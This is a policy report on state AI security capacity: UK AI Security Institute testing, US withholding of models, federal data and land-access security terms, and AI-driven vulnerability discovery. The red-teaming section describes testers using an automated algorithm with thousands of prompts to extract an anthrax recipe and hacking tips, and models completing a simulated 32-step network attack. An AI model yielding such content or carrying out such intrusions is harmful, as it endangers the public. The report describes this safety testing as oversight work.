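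Apart from senior leaders, employees of the UK AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The Star reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package over four years would be $500,000 a year, more than two and a half times the institute's £145,000 maximum. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless judges that the institute has been effective at bringing top technical talent into government.

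The work itself is probably part of the attraction, because a tester at the institute can examine unreleased models from several rival developers, which no job at a single developer offers. If so, access to models also helps the institute recruit, and losing that access would mean losing staff as well as information.

### What the staff can find out

The institute has a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. In May 2026 four experts showed a reporter how they work. They asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. It reports such results to the companies, which try to fix the problem and then tell the institute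 what they did.

The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Few ordinary users could get the answers its testers got, because that takes a custom algorithm and the patience to run it. But a state or a well-organized criminal group could build a similar algorithm.

Another test measures whether a model can stay on track through a long attack. The institute uses a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster. This test is more informative than a set of separate puzzles because a real intruder has to use what one step reveals to plan the next. However, a test network may be easier to attack than a real one, where defenders might notice the intrusion and respond.

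Speed matters as well. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only government organization outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days later, while CISA was still waiting for access weeks after the announcement.

The institute studies some questions that developers have less reason to pursue. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a study led from the institute, measured how far conversations with AI moved the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. It covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The techniques that made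 the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An experiment of this size requires money and expertise, but not access to a non-public model.

It is less clear how much the institute learns about how developers build their models. It advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but the *New York Times* reports that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be true if developers discuss some of their methods but withhold the details and the training data. In that case, the testers can show that a model misbehaves but will often have to guess why.

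In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute advised Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Few heads of government have staff who can give them such advice based on their own experiments. Burnham called for a G-20 agreement in 2027.

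### Agreements with three developers

The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, with OpenAI in July 2025 and with Google DeepMind in December 2025. The first two cover both business and safety work. Anthropic and the government agreed to explore how Claude could improve public services, and to keep working with the AI Security Institute on AI's capabilities and security risks. OpenAI agreed to explore public-sector uses and investment in British computing infrastructure, and to expand its exchange of technical information with the institute.

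Google DeepMind has a separate research memorandum with the institute. It covers shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, as well as joint publications and research on topics such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

None of these memorandums is legally binding, so a developer that withholds a model breaks no enforceable promise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that the institute cannot legally compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill. They add that changing this would take legislation.

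Combining the two subjects in one document benefits both sides. A company that hopes to sell to British ministries has a reason to stay on good terms with British testers. But the government also wants investment and cheap AI services from the same companies, so it may be reluctant to complain loudly when one of them withholds a model.

### The American request of September 2026

On September 24, 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, traces the request to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's office. One senior official explained that the White House made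 the request "because they're American companies" and because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to expand access. The institute's new director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

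The official told Politico that American policy had been to review models first "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with what happened in April, when the institute received Mythos and published results within a week. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the first American review was very quick.

The September request fit the exclusive preview that Executive Order 14409 gives the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, had drawn attention to that preview in June. But the preview lasts at most 30 days, while the request was to wait until the American tests ended.

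Anthropic was formally free to refuse, but it had strong reasons to agree, since the government had imposed export controls on it in June, three days after it launched Fable 5. According to Bloomberg, the government barred the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Complying selectively was so difficult that Anthropic suspended access for all customers, according to RUSI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

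The administration soon changed its mind. On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two news stories, but the institute was already without Mythos 5.1 when the first story appeared.

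A few weeks without new models probably did little lasting damage. The more serious problem is that Britain's money, staff and computing could not prevent the interruption. The institute had the capacity to test Mythos 5.1 throughout, but an office in Washington decided whether it would get access. The reversal allows developers to share their models but does not require them to, so Britain still has no right to access.

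Legislation could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. A purchase contract might achieve part of this sooner, if the government agreed to buy a developer's services only on the condition that the institute received each new model before release. In September, such a term would have given Anthropic a legal reason to turn down an informal request. It would not have helped against an export control, because contracts commonly excuse a seller whose own government forbids delivery. Britain is also a much smaller customer than the United States, so a developer that had to choose between them would probably give up the British sale.

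The institute can do a lot without early access to models. It can test them after release, study openly available ones and improve Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for British firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure, so that an accreditation body could certify them. They also suggest research on how to verify claims about AI and trace the actions of AI agents. These are sensible ways to become less dependent on Washington, but they can only partly replace early access, because testing after release comes too late to fix a dangerous model before the public gets it.

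### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 people in the first group, most of them early in their careers, for two-year terms paying roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The recruits work on software, data, AI and cybersecurity across federal agencies.

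About two dozen companies signed up as partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. They can offer training and mentors, and let experienced engineering managers take leave to work for the government. They also agreed to consider hiring people who finish the program. This route back to industry may attract young engineers who would not choose a career in government.

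| | UK AI Security Institute | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing AI models and studying their risks | Building and protecting agencies' own systems |
| Size | More than 100 technical staff | Initial goal of about 1,000 recruits |
| Top pay, apart from senior leaders | £145,000 (about $195,000) | About $200,000 |
| What companies contribute | Access to models, mostly before release | Training, managers on leave and possible jobs afterward |

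The top salaries are almost the same, so higher pay cannot explain why Britain has been better at staffing a testing institute. The institute's larger budget, its freedom to do research and its early access to models are more likely reasons.

The Tech Force does not add much to the government's ability to test frontier models, unless agencies send recruits to CAISI. It could make agencies better customers, because an engineer who has run a computing cluster can tell whether a developer's description of its security makes sense and can help a purchasing office write a contract requirement that an auditor could check. Two years is rather short, since a large procurement can take more than a year to sign and the engineer may have left before anyone tests whether the requirement works. The government would also have to replace about 500 people every year to keep 1,000 in place on two-year appointments.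 A recruit who waits six months for a security clearance has only 18 months left for classified work.

Executive Order 14409 tried to direct more of this hiring toward cybersecurity. Section 2(f) gave OPM 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to expand the Tech Force's "hiring and placement pathways" for information cybersecurity specialists. The Federal Register text sets no number of recruits, salary or budget, and makes the whole order subject to available funds. OPM could comply by opening new routes for applicants, even if few people came through them. The same section gave the Pentagon and CISA only 30 days to act on defending federal systems, so that work was due a month before the new routes for hiring people to do it.

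### Conflicts of interest

Someone who used to work at OpenAI, or hopes to work there later, may hesitate to write a damaging report about it. Owning shares in the company makes this conflict of interest worse. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found the UK institute and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 reports suggested that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive". The sale removed the conflict, but a government that requires every engineer to sell such shares will lose many of them.

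US law covers part of the problem. Federal employees generally commit a crime if they take part in a particular matter, such as a contract with one company, that would affect their own finances. The same rule applies if the matter would affect the finances of a company that still employs them or has arranged to employ them later. A manager on leave from Google with a right to return therefore has to stay out of Google's contracts unless the agency grants a waiver. Former federal employees may never represent a company before an agency on a specific contract they personally worked on while in government.

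These rules have gaps. A former government employee can usually advise a new employer behind the scenes. The criminal rule does not cover the broadest policy decisions, such as a cybersecurity strategy for the whole economy, even though a technologist's loyalty to a former employer could influence them. The law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets, but they will still remember what they saw, so developers may be reluctant to show an unreleased model to someone who will be working for a competitor next year.

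Stricter rules would also have drawbacks. A conflict rule would bar an engineer who spent five years at one developer from working on that developer's systems, which are the ones she knows best. A long ban on returning to industry would deter recruits who accept low pay because it is temporary. A ban on hiring from industry would leave agencies to train their own experts, and companies could then hire them away at several times the salary.

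The pay figures support the argument that governments cannot staff this work without people who come from industry and may go back. There is less evidence on whether such people favor the companies. The UK institute has leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its staff have broken the safeguards of every leading model they tested, including OpenAI's and Google's. That counts against the claim that people from industry will shield their former employers entirely. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is more lenient toward some developers when it decides what to publish.

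Evidence on turnover is also limited, though the institute's leadership changed quickly in 2026. De Zoete had replaced Beaumont by September. At the end of that month Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team before joining, gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and adviser to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gave personal circumstances as the reason. Leung stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, so she didn't go straight back to a developer, but one case is little evidence of what other staff will do.

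The government's dependence on the companies may matter more than testers' career plans. Testers who want access to the next model have a reason to be tactful about the current one, even if they never intend to work in industry. The October spending package added to this dependence. The Treasury announced £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and said OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If the institute finds something alarming in either company's model, ministers will have to decide how prominently to publicize the finding while that company is helping to fund their new laboratory. Conflict-of-interest rules for individual employees do not address this problem.

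## Federal data, computing and land: security terms attached to access

The US government can ask AI companies for better security when it shares its data, supercomputers and land with them, as well as when it buys from them. Conditions on access can apply to companies that have little interest in selling to federal agencies. An agency can ask for more when the company needs the deal more than the agency does, but in the oldest American program the companies were the donors.

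### The National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and students access to computing, data and models that many could not get otherwise. NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental partners, whose contributions differ greatly in size.

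| Contributor | What it offered the pilot |
|---|---|
| Energy Department | Time on its Summit supercomputer, AI test systems and training |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Biomedical data, some of it restricted, and the platforms that hold it |
| NASA, the weather agency NOAA, the Geological Survey, the Patent Office, and the Agriculture and Education departments | Datasets, including the 2022 Census of Agriculture |
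| The Pentagon and its research agency DARPA | Expertise, a toolkit for responsible AI and open-source testing tools |
| NIST, the Food and Drug Administration and Veterans Affairs | Expertise and test methods |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to leading models |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
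| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects |
| Meta | Help for researchers who use its Llama models |

By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. It was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) $35 million over five years to run an operations center that will coordinate the partners and support users. That is $7 million a year, less than a quarter of what Nvidia alone pledged to the pilot, so NAIRR will still depend on donated computing. Congress has not written the program into law, although in 2026 a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so, as MeriTalk noted.

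NSF's list of contributions includes no promise by a developer to protect its model weights. Demanding one in return for a gift would have been odd, and a researcher who uses Claude over the internet never receives the weights. NAIRR's main security work concerns data. The NIH and the Energy Department lead NAIRR Secure, a branch that explores how researchers can use restricted records, such as medical ones, in protected computing environments.

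### What the Genesis Mission offers

The Genesis Mission gives the government more to bargain with. President Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order required the Energy Department to build a single platform for AI-driven science. The department owns 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons, and contractors run most of them.

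The order describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest collection of their kind, but names none of them. It gave the department 120 days to choose the first data and models, and to plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and approved companies. The platform should also offer the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, specialized scientific models and robotic laboratories. The order combines sharing with strict vetting, which is consistent with the administration's earlier AI Action Plan, which called scientific data a "national strategic asset" (Hendrix, 2025).

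By December 18, 2025, 24 organizations had signed memorandums of understanding. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists them all:

- Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which develop frontier models;
- the chip designers AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and Nvidia;
- the computing suppliers Amazon Web Services, Armada, CoreWeave, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Oracle;
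- Accenture, DrivenData, Palantir, Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus, Radical AI and XPRIZE.

These memorandums commit the companies to little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as an agreement to "explore opportunities" for further work. Binding terms come later, when a company joins a funded project or asks for data.

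### Results after one year

The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports that by its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 33 national challenges and a new supercomputer, Lux, which went online in less than a year. A $293 million funding round in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The department announced the last 18 of the year's projects in October (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

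*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also pledged support. The total had reached $2.5 billion by late November. Much of this help comes from members of the mission's consortium, which the Department of Energy set up as a single point of access to its members' resources. The consortium has working groups on subjects such as data standards and model validation, and it grew from about 40 organizations in July to about 70 in November.

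These figures mostly measure money and participation, and the projects are young. GridFM 2.0, for example, aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours, according to the fact sheet. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, that making existing datasets ready for AI still requires "a huge amount of effort". A company that signed a memorandum in 2025 to get access to the government's data may therefore still be waiting for some of it.

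Gil also said that funding limits the mission's impact. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in fiscal 2027. The companies' pledges are more than five times the Senate figure, although they cover no stated period and probably value the companies' own products near list price.

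### What outside partners must accept

Executive Order 14363 directed the Department of Energy to write standard partnership agreements, with "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity. The department posted the resulting *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) in July for one of the mission's funding rounds. Under these samples, a project has two layers of agreement. The department signs a funding agreement with the winning organization, and the members of the project team, often including a national laboratory, sign a project agreement with each other. The second layer can include a data use agreement.

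The funding agreement has the strictest vetting terms. A foreign organization with no legal or physical presence in the United States needs a waiver to take part. China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus may not own or control any member of the team. Project leaders must disclose their foreign connections and other sources of funding, and the company must report most changes within 15 business days. If the department finds a risk, it can exclude a person, restrict access to data or end the agreement, and nobody can appeal its vetting decisions. All work must take place in the United States unless the department grants a waiver.

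The sample funding agreement covers only unclassified research that the participants could publish, and it gives them no access to classified information. A company that thinks its research has produced a result that ought to be secret must notify the department, send the information by registered mail to a post office box in Maryland, which keeps it out of ordinary email, and restrict access while it waits for an answer. For most subjects, the duty to restrict access ends 30 days after the department receives the package, even if nobody has replied; for nuclear information, the limit is 90 days.

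The data use agreement contains most of the cybersecurity terms. It refers the parties to two NIST catalogs of security controls, one for federal systems (SP 800-53) and one for sensitive information on contractors' systems (SP 800-171). Each person should have only the access their work requires, and the parties must keep logs. The parties may use only cloud services that both have approved in advance, and those services must meet FedRAMP or equivalent requirements where applicable.

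The sample also covers model weights, unlike the federal clauses that protect only the government's information. Its term "AI artifact" includes the weights of any model that the parties create, use or improve under the agreement, and each party must promptly tell the other about a security incident that affects an AI artifact. A developer that brought its own commercial model to a project would apparently have to tell the laboratory if someone stole the weights. The sample leaves unclear whether this duty applies when the thief took a copy from a part of the developer's network unrelated to the project.

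Other parts of the security terms are vague. They say "promptly" without giving a number of hours. The controls need only be "commensurate with data/model sensitivity", so each laboratory and company must work out what that means. This is hard to reconcile with the order's call for uniform rules. The terms are also only samples, which the parties may negotiate.

Enforcement is also indirect. Before the department pays for a finished dataset or model, the company must sign a certificate about its rights to the data and software. A false certificate could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, but the certificate does not cover security. The department can visit the site and inspect records, and could find a security violation by doing so, but it would need staff who know what to look for.

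### How a dataset would pass from a laboratory to a company

Suppose a national laboratory has ten years of sensor readings and repair notes from electrical substations. An American AI developer wants to use them to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) to predict which transformers will fail. The dataset and the deal are imaginary, but the terms come from the department's samples.

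| Step | Main requirement | What happens in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Disclosures by project leaders; limits on foreign ownership | The developer names its lead researchers, and the department approves them |
| Classification | The company receives no classified information | A laboratory reviewer removes readings from a substation that supplies a weapons site |
| Privacy | No personal data without written authorization; a check for re-identification | The laboratory replaces technicians' names with codes, then checks whether their shifts and locations still identify them |
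| Export and other controls | Written authorization for restricted data; government approval for some foreign access | The laboratory deletes exact locations and equipment settings |
| Storage | Only services that both parties have approved | The records go to an approved cloud in the United States, whose owner may not train on them |
| Training | Use of the laboratory's data only for the project | The developer fine-tunes one model |
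| Testing | A check that the model has not memorized its data; a safety review if it could enable serious harm | The developer adds invented repair notes to the training data and tests whether the model repeats them |
| Return | Cleaned data, the model, a report and documentation | The laboratory and other scientists get access through the department's American Science Cloud |

The classification and export steps could slow the project down most. An attacker could use ten years of readings from every substation in a region to find where the grid is weakest, even though a single reading may be harmless. The reviewer has to judge the whole collection and what a model could infer from it. Removing locations makes the data safer but could make the predictions worse, since local heat and salt air affect how long a transformer lasts.

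Staffing could also be a problem. The sample defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen, including permanent residents. If some of the records remain export-controlled, the developer may need government approval before a foreign national can work with them. AI companies employ many engineers from abroad, so this requirement could exclude the people best able to do the work.

The developer would probably also like to use the records to train its next general model. The laboratory's original records count as "background" material, which the developer may use only to carry out the project. But under the sample agreement, cleaning the records creates a new project dataset, which the parties may use for internal, noncommercial research. The developer might argue that an experimental training run qualifies as such research. A careful laboratory would add a sentence forbidding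 the use of the original or cleaned records to train any other model.

For ownership of the fine-tuned weights, the sample offers three choices:

- The party that trained the model owns the weights, subject to the license of the original model.
- Both parties own the weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for the specific task.

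A frontier developer would probably insist on the first, because fine-tuned weights usually contain most of what made the original model valuable. For the same reason, it might keep the weights off the government's cloud and offer access through its own servers. That would avoid creating another copy that could be stolen, but scientists would depend on the company to keep the model running.

Some projects can avoid part of this paperwork. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, under which a contractor runs the physics laboratory for the department, requires a data use agreement for proprietary projects but not for work under its open-data terms. Partners in proprietary projects can usually keep new data confidential for up to five years.

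### Release, secure access and training where the data are

In the substation example, the data moves to a cloud that both parties approved. A government could also publish a dataset, require researchers to use it inside a secure facility, or let a model train on data held at several sites without collecting it in one place.

Publishing data is the cheapest way to share it and helps the most people. NOAA distributes some of its data openly, and a small company can download them without hiring a lawyer. But nobody can recall a file once others have copied it, and foreign developers can train on it too. Publishing also leaves the government nothing to trade for better security, because a company that can already download the data has no reason to accept conditions.

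With secure access, the records stay on systems that the agency or a trusted host controls, and staff can check what leaves. This suits medical records, which are valuable to researchers and harmful if they leak. Palantir, for example, supports NAIRR Secure through software that already runs at the NIH. Secure access is harder when a frontier developer wants to use its best model. Either the developer brings the weights into the facility, and the government has to protect them, or the records go to the developer's servers and lose the protection of secure access. Staff must also check any model trained on the records before it leaves, because it can memorize parts of them.

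The usual way of training without moving data is federated learning. Each organization trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changed weights. A coordinator averages them, giving more influence to organizations with more records, and sends out the new version for another round. Suppose three electric utilities have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and one particular weight comes back from them as 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. The new value is

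0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.44.

The coordinator never sees a record, but it can sometimes infer training examples from the changes they cause in the weights. The utilities can add random noise to hide individual records, which reduces accuracy somewhat, or encrypt their updates so that the coordinator sees only the total.

| Method | Who holds the records during training | Main risk to the records | Effect on the security of the weights |
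|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Anyone who downloads them | Nobody can withdraw them | None |
| Secure access | The agency or a trusted host | A trained model or other output carries private details away | The host must protect any weights that come in |
| Federated learning | Each original owner | Changes in the weights reveal individual records | Every owner needs a copy of the model |

Federated learning protects the data but exposes the model's weights, because each hospital or utility that trains a copy of a frontier model becomes another place to steal it from, probably with much weaker defenses than the developer's. The approach makes more sense for small specialized models and for models whose weights are already public. Investment so far looks modest; NSF's list includes up to $500,000 in cloud credits from one partner for projects with sensitive or distributed data.

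### Leasing land for data centers

The government could ask for more in exchange for land. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on January 14, six days before he left office. The order required the Pentagon and the Energy Department each to find at least three sites, if possible, where companies could build data centers able to train frontier models.

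The order defined "lab-security measures" as steps against unauthorized access and against physical, cyber and other threats to a data center's operation or to the information and other assets inside it. Companies that wanted a site would have to propose such measures, including rules on who and what could enter. Security would be one of 16 criteria the agencies considered in choosing the winners.

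The leases themselves would have included several requirements related to security:

- The company would follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The Commerce Department, through NIST and its AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), would identify these standards.
- The owner or operator of the data center would sign a memorandum with the institute to allow research on the models and evaluations of their risks.
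- The company would report its investors and limit the involvement of anyone whom the Pentagon or the Energy Department considered a security risk.
- It would cooperate in regular assessments of what the models meant for national security and, where appropriate, sell the government access at market rates or better.

The first requirement explicitly covered model weights that a company developed, used or stored at the site, whoever owned them. It is unclear whether the standards would also have covered copies of a model trained there that the company kept on servers elsewhere. If not, the lease would have protected the copy at the site well but let the company decide how to secure the others.

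The second would have made the institute's voluntary testing agreements a condition of the lease. The memorandum might still have been vague about which models the institute could test and when, so the condition was weaker than a right to inspect.

The order left the agencies considerable freedom. They had to include these terms only as far as the law, national security or the public interest allowed, and NIST still had to choose the standards. The security terms also came with many other requirements. A company would have to pay fair market value for the land, buy enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour, and plan to offer spare computing to startups. A developer that disliked any of these terms could build on private land instead.

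President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, 190 days after Biden signed it and about three weeks after the deadline for announcing the winning companies. He replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which told the Interior and Energy departments to offer federal sites for data centers, and the Pentagon to lease suitable land on military bases. It also promised large projects faster permits and financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives.

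The new order does not mention model weights or require testing agreements. Military leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection is the military's term for keeping its own people, equipment and bases safe, so the phrase naturally covers guards, fences and checks on the tenant's visitors. It does not clearly cover defenses against a hacker copying a model from the tenant's servers. The section on land has no such phrase for sites under the Interior and Energy departments.

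Individual leases can be stricter than the order. The statutes under which the Pentagon and the Energy Department lease land let them set terms they think promote national security or the public interest, so an official could copy the old requirement on weights into a new lease without waiting for Congress or the White House. The revocation ended the instruction to do this, and protection now depends on what each agency asks for and what each tenant will accept.

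Enforcing such a lease would be harder than writing it. A landlord's strongest remedy is eviction, but a threat to evict a company from a data center that cost billions of dollars is unlikely to be credible when the violation is a few missing security logs. Smaller penalties would be more useful, such as higher rent until the company fixes a problem, or a ban on storing new models at the site until it passes an inspection. The agency should settle these penalties before construction starts, when the company still needs its signature.

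### Research gains, privacy and private profit

The benefits for researchers are clearest in NAIRR. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes doctoral students at the University of Utah who are testing whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. Smaller organizations would benefit from the answer, but the work has little obvious commercial reward for a frontier developer. NAIRR also gave 5,000 hours of supercomputer time to expand the work of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

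Sharing weather measurements harms nobody's privacy, but medical records can identify patients even without their names. The department's sample agreement therefore bans personal data by default and provides for testing trained models for leaks. These are good precautions, although a test can miss something that a determined attacker would extract. They also don't help a patient who objects to a company using her records at all. Agencies could limit projects to uses that patients have agreed to, but the datasets would be smaller and perhaps less representative.

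Security terms may also favor large companies. According to a December 2025 legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, organizations with established systems for cybersecurity, export control and vetting will "move to the front of the line". That seems right, since a startup with 12 employees cannot easily document hundreds of security controls. Weaker rules would help it compete but would also make the data easier to steal. The government would do better to provide a secure computing environment that small companies can use, so that each doesn't have to build its own. Standard agreements also help a little, because a startup can sign one without paying lawyers to draft it, though partners will have little room to negotiate, according to the same commentary.

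The companies that donate to these programs have commercial reasons to do so. Cloud credits introduce future customers to a supplier's products, and scientists who build their software around one company's model may find it expensive to switch. The department says that products for the Genesis Mission will work with different computing architectures. This should reduce the risk of dependence on one hardware supplier, but it does less for a laboratory that relies on one developer's model.

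Critics can also object that companies will profit from data that taxpayers paid for. The sample agreement addresses this objection with two options. Under the first, the company gets a permanent license to deploy the project's model in the United States without further payment, and the department and the laboratory promise not to distribute the project's nonpublic data outside the government for two years, except to some contractors. Under the second, the department and the laboratory's contractor get the deployment license, and the company can keep using the material but can distribute it only to contractors who help it.

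The first option is generous to the company, since the government funds part of the work, supplies the data and then waits while its partner builds a market. The defense is that a company may not invest in a product that competitors can copy immediately, and a model that nobody maintains does little for the public. The license is also non-exclusive, and the government keeps the right to use what the project produces. Which option is fairer depends mostly on who pays. A two-year head start seems reasonable if the company contributes most of the money and engineering, but a company that mainly contributes credits for its own products has a weaker claim.

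Scientists also worry that money for AI comes out of other research. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. If the reports were true, the diversion would weaken the case for the program even on its own terms, because the experiments that lost funding would have produced the next datasets.

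## Sharing software vulnerabilities and threat intelligence with AI companies

AI developers and governments also exchange security warnings. Some are about vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let an attacker break in. AI models now find far more of these than people can fix, and in the summer of 2026 the US government created a clearinghouse for them. Other warnings are about threats to the developers themselves from spies, disloyal employees, and competitors who use a model's answers to copy it. To protect developers, the government has mainly told its security agencies to seek partnerships with willing companies.

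### Claude Mythos and the backlog of software flaws

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. The company had concluded that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation so that they could repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day in response to the alarm over Mythos.

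The partners' head start was probably short, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack by April 30. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that large AI companies support, told Congress that neither model should have come as a surprise (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He pointed out that Google's Big Sleep agent had already found about 20 unknown flaws in open-source software by August 2025.

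The security expert Bruce Schneier was more skeptical of the project. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had patches yet and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

Later figures support the complaint about patches. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) covers flaws that its models found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain:

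| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and a patch protects only the users who install it. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without having the outside firms check them, so some may be false alarms.

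The dashboard partly addresses the complaint about secrecy. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a code computed from the details. When it later releases those details, anyone can check that they match the code. Until then, outsiders have to trust the company's totals, but publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers.

AI has already made software flaws much easier to detect, and the slow steps are now checking and repairing them. Yet Section 2(e) of the executive order told budget officials to look for grant money for AI that detects flaws.

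### How a flaw moves through the clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order directed the Treasury Secretary to form the clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on July 14, which was 12 days after the deadline. Companies take part voluntarily. White House (2026) describes the participants as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies, without naming any. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists Anthropic as an expected participant.

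Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online system run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The main steps, and the difficulties that experts have raised, are as follows:

| Step | Who does the work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Companies, agencies and researchers, using models such as Mythos | Outsiders will keep scanning the same software |
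| Intake | The CERT Coordination Center and CISA | Most people report a flaw to the software's maker first |
| Validation | Automated tools, then human analysts | The center may have too few analysts |
| Ranking | Engineers from government and industry | They need to know which flaws attackers are likely to use |
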